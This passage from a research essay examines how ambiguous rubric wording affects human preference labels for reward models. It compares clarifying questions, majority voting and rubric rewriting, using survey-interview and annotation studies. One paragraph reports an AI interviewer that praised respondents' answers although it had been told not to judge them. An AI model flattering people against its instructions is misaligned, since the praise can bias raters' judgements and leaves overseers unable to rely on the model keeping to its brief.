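Letting a model elaborate a rubric seems riskier. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for AI research agents with more than 2,500 criteria written by experts. According to Han and Kim, that work found gains from concrete examples but losses when a language model expanded the criteria. Han and Kim also had their own editor rewrite each rubric once, without information about disagreements and with an instruction not to add requirements. This changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every dataset. A model confined to the existing requirements may do less harm than one that invents detail, but it may not help much.

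### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

Rewriting a rubric item can reduce only the disagreement that its wording causes. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. Physicians judging the same response against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between the 34 criteria explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the method.

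That share understates how much the criteria differ. Whether physicians disagree on a case is a yes-or-no outcome, so most of its variance would remain even if each criterion had its own fixed rate of disagreement. With an average disagreement rate of 22.5%, the total variance is roughly 0.225 × 0.775 = 0.174. The estimated share for this simple measure, 3.9%, is 0.0068 of that total, and its square root is 0.08. Disagreement rates therefore varied between criteria with a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. If rewriting brought every criterion to one standard deviation below the average, physicians would still disagree on about 14% of cases.

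Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that much of the remaining disagreement comes from the combination of a particular response and a particular criterion. Similarly, the question about dogs became ambiguous only when the image showed a wolf. Such cases are a reason to answer raters' questions as they arise rather than rewrite a few bad items in advance. But the analysis can't show how much disagreement those answers would remove. The remaining disagreement also includes physicians' own inconsistency, which the analysis can't separate out because no physician graded the same case twice.

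The wording of users' messages was more clearly associated with disagreement. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the message lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The rate was almost the same, 13.4%, where the medical facts were uncertain. These categories describe what the user wrote, not the criteria, so the difference is not evidence that clearer rubric items would help. A benchmark designer could reduce this disagreement by adding the missing context to the conversation.

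### Suggested labels

Suppose a model suggests B for the kettle pair, and two of the four raters who had read the item correctly switch to B. Eight raters now choose B, so agreement rises from 47% to 64% while accuracy falls from 40% to 20%. Anchoring is the psychological term for this pull towards the first answer a person sees.

In the experiment on quotes described earlier, crowd workers followed suggestions very often. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports that when workers labelled quotes about health and vaccination without help, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed. When other workers could see the proposals, majorities chose 81% to 87% of them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI system did not prevent this. The theme that people had based vaccine decisions on data went from 4 of the 200 quotes to 19 when workers saw the suggestions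 as text.

Labels like these inflate the score of the model that suggested them. GPT-4's F1 score, which measures how well its labels matched the workers' on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when workers had seen its suggestions, although its own labels hadn't changed. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers had seen Llama's suggestions. A developer could likewise overestimate how well a model performs as a judge by evaluating it against preference labels produced with its own suggestions.

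The suggestions didn't save time either. Workers took an average of 54 seconds per quote without help, 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions and 91 seconds with Llama's. Those who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may account for some of the increase. They said they understood the task better, but their results on comprehension questions did not change significantly. A project therefore can't rely on raters' own reports to find out whether it has clarified anything.

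The study had no independent correct answers, so it can't establish whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse. It also doesn't show that experts would follow suggestions as readily as crowd workers.

Suggestions did save time in a study of ambiguous video. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2025) asked 18 volunteers to divide videos into segments and mark each segment as normal or abnormal. Each volunteer annotated five videos from scratch and five with segments proposed by software, in random order. The proposed segments cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds. Suggestions probably save more work here because marking where each event starts and ends takes longer than choosing a theme for a quote.

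Agreement between annotators was 0.67 with the suggestions and 0.62 without them, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Accuracy, which Gutiérrez and colleagues measure as agreement with a consensus, was almost the same (0.64 with the suggestions and 0.63 without). They conclude that the suggestions made annotators more consistent without distorting their judgement.

The consensus can't support that conclusion on its own. Gutiérrez and colleagues built it from all six people who annotated each video, and three of them had seen the suggestions. If those three accepted a wrong segment and one other person agreed, the error became part of the standard. A fairer test would compare both groups with annotations from people who hadn't seen the suggestions, or with labels the task owner had fixed in advance.

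### Chat assistants that answer questions

A chat assistant for raters would wait for a question, explain the item and leave the label to the rater. The AI interviewers in several recent survey studies instead ask the questions themselves and press people for fuller answers. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, had a model interview people in Germany about migration. They distinguish this from attempts to improve standardised surveys, such as by clarifying what a question means. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) compares four ways of probing for answers.

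Some probes only make an answer fit the available options. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) describes AI interviewers that can ask again when a respondent says "liberal" but the options are "somewhat liberal" and "very liberal". The respondent learns that the answer needs to be more specific, but not what "liberal" means. A strictly standardised human interviewer could ask the same follow-up.

Probing could still reveal misreadings, as workers' explanations do in Sprout. If a model asked each kettle rater why they chose B, several would probably say that the user hadn't mentioned bleach. They would remain mistaken until someone sent them a definition.

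None of these studies measures whether a chat assistant's explanations make people's answers more accurate, but they do reveal some problems that a project would need to control. Wuttke, Aßenmacher and colleagues (2024), in an earlier study also titled *AI Conversational Interviewing*, compared five interviews led by AI with six led by students. The researchers had told the model not to judge people's answers, but it sometimes praised them, for instance calling a definition of politics "quite insightful". A rater who proposes a reading of "unnecessary" and receives similar praise may take it as confirmation. The students accounted for 75% of the cases where an interviewer suggested an answer. With so few interviews, these results only illustrate what can go wrong.

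People may also agree too readily with what a chatbot proposes. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) tested a chatbot that sorted people's answers into categories and asked them to confirm the result. This led to more false positives, probably because people tend to say yes. An assistant that defines "unnecessary" for a rater and then adds "so response A fails, doesn't it?" would be suggesting a label as well as clarifying the rubric.

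Clarification can be hard to separate from suggestion, even afterwards. In *ConvScale* (Qin, Meng and colleagues, 2026), 18 people completed a questionnaire about their confidence in handling problems, and an AI system also interviewed them and scored their answers on the same scale. Where the two scores differed, participants saw both, with the system's reasons, and chose a final score. They took the system's score in 38 of 72 cases and kept their own in 31. Some said the system had clarified what the points on the scale meant, while others said it had corrected their tendency to underrate themselves. Because participants saw the explanation and the proposed score together, nobody can tell which of the two persuaded them.

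A model's answers can also change when the developer replaces the model. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues found that their interviewer lost focus and asked too many questions when they switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5, so they went back to the older model. Answers may also vary within a single version. In Han and Kim's repeated runs with the original SummEval rubric, the scores from OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna model differed in 24.6% of comparisons. Han and Kim tested scores rather than explanations of a rubric, but a project should still check whether its assistant gives the same definition each time.

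The rubric owner can avoid much of this variation by approving an answer once and having the assistant repeat it word for word. Like a human answerer, the assistant can work without seeing either response. New questions would go to the owner. If the assistant instead makes up a definition that the owner has not supplied, it is in the same position as Han and Kim's editor, and its guess may reach every rater who asks.

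## Clarification compared with more raters or a better rubric

A project could spend the time it takes to answer raters' questions on having several raters label each pair and vote, or on testing the rubric on a small batch and rewriting unclear items before the main work begins. Nobody appears to have compared all three approaches on the same budget, but the interview experiments, research on noisy labels and a few pilot studies each provide partial evidence.

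### Correct answers per minute

Each respondent in Schober and colleagues' laboratory answered 12 questions, half of them about complicated cases. Under strict standardisation, respondents got about 98% of the straightforward cases and 27% of the complicated ones right. That is 6 × 0.98 + 6 × 0.27 = 7.5 correct answers in a median of 3.41 minutes, or 2.2 a minute. In conversational interviews, they got 98% and 87% right, or 11.1 correct answers in 11.47 minutes, which is 1.0 a minute.

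The 98% needs checking, because the 2004 paper gives it only for the interviewers who worked in their usual way. Conrad and Schober's 1996 report, the first on the strict and conversational groups, gives 97% and 28% without clarification and 98% and 87% with it. The totals are still 7.5 and 11.1.

Strict standardisation looks more than twice as productive on this measure, but the measure doesn't count wrong answers. In 11.47 minutes, a strict interviewer could ask about 40 questions and get 25 right answers and 15 wrong ones. Nearly all the wrong answers would concern complicated cases, where they would outnumber the right ones by almost three to one. In the same time, a conversational interviewer would get 11 right answers and 1 wrong one. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, the two techniques are about equal, at 0.88 and 0.89 net correct answers a minute.

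The net count is more accurate for training a reward model, because a wrong label moves the reward difference in the wrong direction. If 27% of raters chose the intended response on a complicated pair, the fitted difference would be ln(0.27/0.73) = −0.99. If 87% did, it would be 1.90.

These results depend on half the cases being complicated. If one in ten were complicated, clarification would add only 0.7 correct answers per interview but would still require most of the extra talk.

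### Votes on a misread question

Now suppose the project spends the extra time on votes. Three people answer each yes-or-no question independently, and the project keeps the majority answer. If each person is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. When p is 0.98, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. When p is 0.27, it is right 18% of the time with three voters and 13% with five.

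| Use of the time | Minutes for 12 cases | Complicated cases right | Correct answers | Correct per minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer, no clarification | 3.41 | 27% | 7.5 | 2.2 |
| Three votes, no clarification | 10.23 | 18% | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| Clarification on request | 7.4–7.8 | 55–60% (estimate) | 9.2–9.5 | 1.2 |
| Conversational interview | 11.47 | 87% | 11.1 | 1.0 |

Three voters produce fewer correct answers than one. They gain almost nothing on the simple cases, where one voter was already nearly perfect, and lose nine points on the complicated ones.

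Voting reduces scattered errors. If three raters each have a 70% chance of being right and make mistakes for unrelated reasons, such as clicking the wrong button, the majority is right 78% of the time. Voting helps only when each rater's chance of being right is above 50%. Below that, most raters share the error, and voting makes the wrong label more likely.

The 18% assumes that every complicated case has the same 27% accuracy, but everyone may get some cases wrong and almost everyone may get others right. As long as the average is 27%, three independent votes give an accuracy between 18% and 30%. The upper limit applies if everyone is wrong on 64% of the cases and three-quarters of people are right on the rest. Some of the laboratory questions also asked for a number, so wrong answers could be divided among several values and a correct minority could win, which can't happen when raters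 choose between two responses.

In RubricBench, extra computation also failed to make up for poor rubrics, though the fault there was wrong criteria rather than ambiguity. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sample 32 model-written rubrics instead of 4, its accuracy as a judge went from 48.0% to 46.8%. When they gave it eight items from the human-written rubrics instead of two, its accuracy rose from 64.5% to 72.7%.

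### Random and shared errors in reward models

Reward models tolerate a lot of random error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test on 300,000 comparisons in which noise changed 33.6% of the labels. The scaling trend from the clean data persisted, with a slightly looser fit. The researchers suspect that such noise averages out only with additional comparisons. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model still scored 0.757 on the benchmark RewardBench after the researchers made half of its training labels arbitrary. When all the labels were arbitrary, it scored 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

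Arbitrary labels do limited damage because they split about evenly between the two responses. If half the labels are arbitrary and the rest are right, about 75% of all labels are still right, and the fitted reward difference still has the correct sign.

Even random errors can make a reward model worse, though. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a simulation in which each response in some pairs had a 40% to 60% chance of being preferred. As the share of these pairs rose from 10% to 80%, the reward model's regret increased, meaning its choices fell further short of the best available ones. More labels could help here, since the labels are uninformative but not misleading.

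None of these experiments reproduces a misreading that most raters share. The closest discussion is in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which covers biases caused by raters' condition while they work. Drawing on evidence from other kinds of supervised learning, it argues that a reward model will learn a bias that has a consistent direction, affects particular kinds of prompt and is common to many raters, and that a larger dataset doesn't reliably prevent this. A misread rubric item has the same features. Raters who take "unnecessary" to mean "not asked for" will consistently mark down safety advice, but only on prompts that involve a hazard.

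*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that, with real preference data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller starting set produced almost no improvement in the reward model, whereas adding curated pairs improved it steadily. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the full mixture, beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. But curation changes which pairs are included as well as how accurate their labels are, so we can't attribute the result to clearer labels alone.

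A project can also add labels more cheaply by generating them with AI. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) found that, at fixed budgets, AI-generated preference data gave high win rates at a small fraction of the cost of human data, though these levelled off early. Human data took more than ten times the budget to match or exceed AI-generated data on helpfulness, and never matched it on summarisation. The human sources also varied widely in quality. The experiments used small open-weight models, so the ratio may differ for larger ones. Still, a project that mainly wants more labels may not need people to produce them, which is a reason to spend raters' time on making labels accurate.

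A match rate doesn't show whether errors are random or shared. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an AI judge's labels matched human labels 68% of the time. With three judges of that accuracy on every pair, a majority vote would match 76% of the time if their errors were unrelated, but only 68% if they all made the same errors. With human raters, errors that cluster on particular items suggest a shared misreading.

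### When an answer pays for itself

A rubric owner can write down what "unnecessary" means and let every rater use it, whereas an interviewer has to explain "furniture" again to the next respondent. Suppose answering one question takes e minutes of everyone's combined time, and the recorded answer is available for m later pairs. If a share c of those pairs have the complication the question was about, and the answer raises accuracy on them by g, then it corrects m × c × g labels.

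The project could have spent the same e minutes on new pairs. If a label takes t minutes and is right with probability a, that would have produced a × e/t correct labels. Answering the question is the better use of the time when

m > ae/(cgt)

In the laboratory, conversational interviewing added about 0.67 minutes per question. With c at 0.5, g at 0.6 and the strict interviewers' speed and accuracy, m has to be about 5, so each explanation would have had to serve about five questions instead of the one it did serve.

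A rating project can easily pass the threshold, but only if the answer is used on enough pairs. Suppose 50 raters label 100 pairs each, at two minutes a pair, and 80% of their labels are right. In 5% of the pairs, the label depends on whether unrequested safety advice counts as "unnecessary". An answer to that question raises accuracy on those pairs by 30 percentage points, roughly the gain in the laboratory when people had to ask. A private exchange takes 7 minutes. A published answer takes 10 minutes to obtain and write up, plus a minute for each rater to read.

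| Invented project | Private answer | Published answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total time | 7 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Later pairs it reaches | 100 | 5,000 |
| Labels it corrects | 1.5 | 75 |
| Correct labels if raters had spent the time on new pairs | 2.8 | 24 |
| Pairs needed to break even | 187 | 1,600 |

The published answer takes almost nine times as long as the private one and corrects 50 times as many labels. If a wrong label cancels a right one, a in the formula becomes a − 1/2, and the thresholds fall to 70 pairs for the private answer and 600 for the published one. The private answer then just meets its threshold too.

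Questions about rare ambiguities may not be worth answering. If the question mattered in one pair in a thousand, a published answer would need 80,000 pairs to break even on the first count. The formula also assumes that raters remember the definition and apply it correctly. It values every pair equally, although a developer may care much more about a few safety cases than about thousands of kettle questions.

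In 1996, Conrad and Schober recommended strict standardisation only where practitioners could show that their questions fitted people's circumstances straightforwardly. That advice suits large rating projects better than small ones, because a large project has more later labels that benefit from checking the rubric first.

### How much ambiguity a pilot removes

Pilot studies suggest that rewriting the rubric helps but leaves a good deal of disagreement, so raters may still need to ask about ambiguities the pilot missed.

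In *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) had two doctoral students sort 50 extracts from reviews of research papers by the kind of superficial criticism they contained, such as dismissing results as "not novel" without references. Agreement between the students (Cohen's kappa) was 0.31 under the original guidelines. The researchers then expanded some descriptions, renamed some categories and added others, and kappa on the same extracts rose to 0.38. In a third round, with examples in the guidelines and 50 new extracts, it reached 0.52.

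The two students could have improved through practice, so Purkayastha and colleagues repeated all three rounds with people who had not helped to develop the guidelines. The newcomers' kappas were 0.32, 0.36 and 0.48. If 1 − κ is taken as the disagreement beyond chance, it fell by about a quarter, from 0.68 to 0.52. Only 0.04 of that drop came with the new descriptions and categories, and with 50 extracts a change that small could easily be chance. The other 0.12 came when the examples were added, but the extracts also changed in that round and may have been easier. The newcomers had also had practice by then, and none of these figures measures accuracy.

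In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators with teaching experience worked through 456 cases in three batches, discussing disagreements and updating the guidelines between batches. Agreement rose on every measure. Discussion and practice may explain much of this, but the most notable rise was in agreement on how to highlight errors, and it followed a major rewrite of the section on highlighting. This suggests that the rewrite also helped.

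The telephone survey by Conrad and Schober (2000) allows a rough estimate of what rewording alone could achieve. They argue that it works if most misunderstandings concern a few parts of a definition, and if different people misunderstand the same parts. Their counts for five purchase questions show how much this varies:

| Question about | Recorded misunderstandings | Share in the two commonest parts of the definition |
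| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving expenses | 139 | 94% |
| Spirits for home use | 120 | 84% |
| Telephones and accessories | 213 | 64% |
| Home maintenance and repair | 291 | 35% |
| Household furniture | 248 | 25% |

Across all five, the two commonest parts account for 53% of the misunderstandings. Adding two phrases to each question would therefore have prevented about half of them at best. (Some of the counts are purchases that fitted the definition but appeared in only one of a respondent's two interviews, so forgetting may be partly to blame.)

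A pilot can also miss ambiguities by chance. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that used about 50 pilot samples to find missing rules. If an ambiguity affects 5% of pairs, a pilot of 50 has an 8% chance of containing no example of it. If it affects 1%, the chance is 61%. Raters also have to notice the problem. If they asked about only half of the affected pairs in the 5% case, the pilot would miss the ambiguity 28% of the time.

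After revising the guidelines, that project had five annotators label each sample independently. All five gave different labels in only about 1% of cases, which the researchers take as a sign that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of the remaining disagreement. But an item with two readings would normally split annotators three to two or four to one, not five ways, so a problem like the one in the kettle example would hardly affect the 1% figure.

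### A protocol that combines the three

Rewriting, answering questions and voting work best in that order. Three votes turn 27% accuracy into 18%, but they turn 87% into 95%. A project should therefore deal with shared misreadings first and pay for extra raters afterwards, when more of the remaining errors are likely to be scattered. One way to do this is as follows:

1. The rubric owner writes down the intended reading of each item and labels a set of test pairs before hearing any questions.
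2. A few raters label a pilot batch, ask about anything unclear and explain their choices where they disagree.
3. The owner answers each question once, in terms of a category such as "safety advice that the user didn't request", and puts the answer next to the item for everyone.
4. New raters label fresh pairs and the owner's test pairs. If they still misread an item, the owner revises it and tries again.
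5. The main work begins with questions still open. The owner publishes answers at set times, each with a new version number, and raters relabel the earlier pairs that the answer affects.
6. The owner freezes the rubric. Raters finish the remaining pairs independently, and the owner saves any further questions for the next project.

The break-even rule suggests when to freeze. In the invented project, a new answer is no longer worth adding once fewer than 1,600 pairs remain, or fewer than 600 if wrong labels cancel right ones. The owner should still correct a serious safety error after that point. Relabelling an old pair takes as long as labelling a new one, so if pairs are plentiful, the project could discard the affected labels and label new pairs of the same kind.

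*Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) supports much of this. It recommends revising the guidelines, annotating again and then freezing them for the whole dataset, and reports from experience that two rounds are usually enough. It has the same experts annotate both times and judges success by their agreement, recommending a kappa of at least 0.8. For ambiguous items, new raters and the owner's test pairs are a safer check, because kappa can't detect a misreading that the raters share.

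### A trial of the alternatives

A trial could assign raters at random to three conditions. In the first, raters would get only the rubric. In the second, each rater could also ask questions and get private replies. In the third, the answer to any rater's question would go to everyone in that condition.

Published answers complicate the randomisation, because one good question can improve the labels of everyone who reads the reply. Fifty raters who share one set of answers therefore provide only one independent test of published answers. The researchers should form small teams, assign whole teams to conditions, and keep each team's answers from the others. If accuracy on complicated pairs varied between teams with a standard deviation of 10 points, about eight teams per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about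 17 teams per condition. The standard deviation is a guess, which a small pilot could replace with an estimate.

Before recruiting anyone, the rubric owner would write definitions for the ambiguous items, label every pair and mark each pair as straightforward or complicated. The people answering questions would have the definitions but would not see the responses or the owner's labels. Several of them should answer the private questions, with raters assigned to them at random. West and colleagues found that explanations didn't substantially increase differences between interviewers, and random assignment would test whether the same is true of people who answer raters' questions.

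Accuracy on the complicated pairs would be the main outcome. The researchers should also record accuracy on the straightforward pairs, the direction of errors, and the total time, including time spent waiting, writing answers and reading them. To compare clarification with voting, they could add raters to the first condition until its total time matched the third's, then score its majority votes.

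Half the teams in each condition should use the original rubric and half a version rewritten after a pilot. If answers to raters' questions help with the original rubric but not with the rewritten one, rewriting the rubric after a pilot is enough. The researchers could also give some extra teams the finished list of published answers without letting them ask questions, a group the WingIt experiment lacked.
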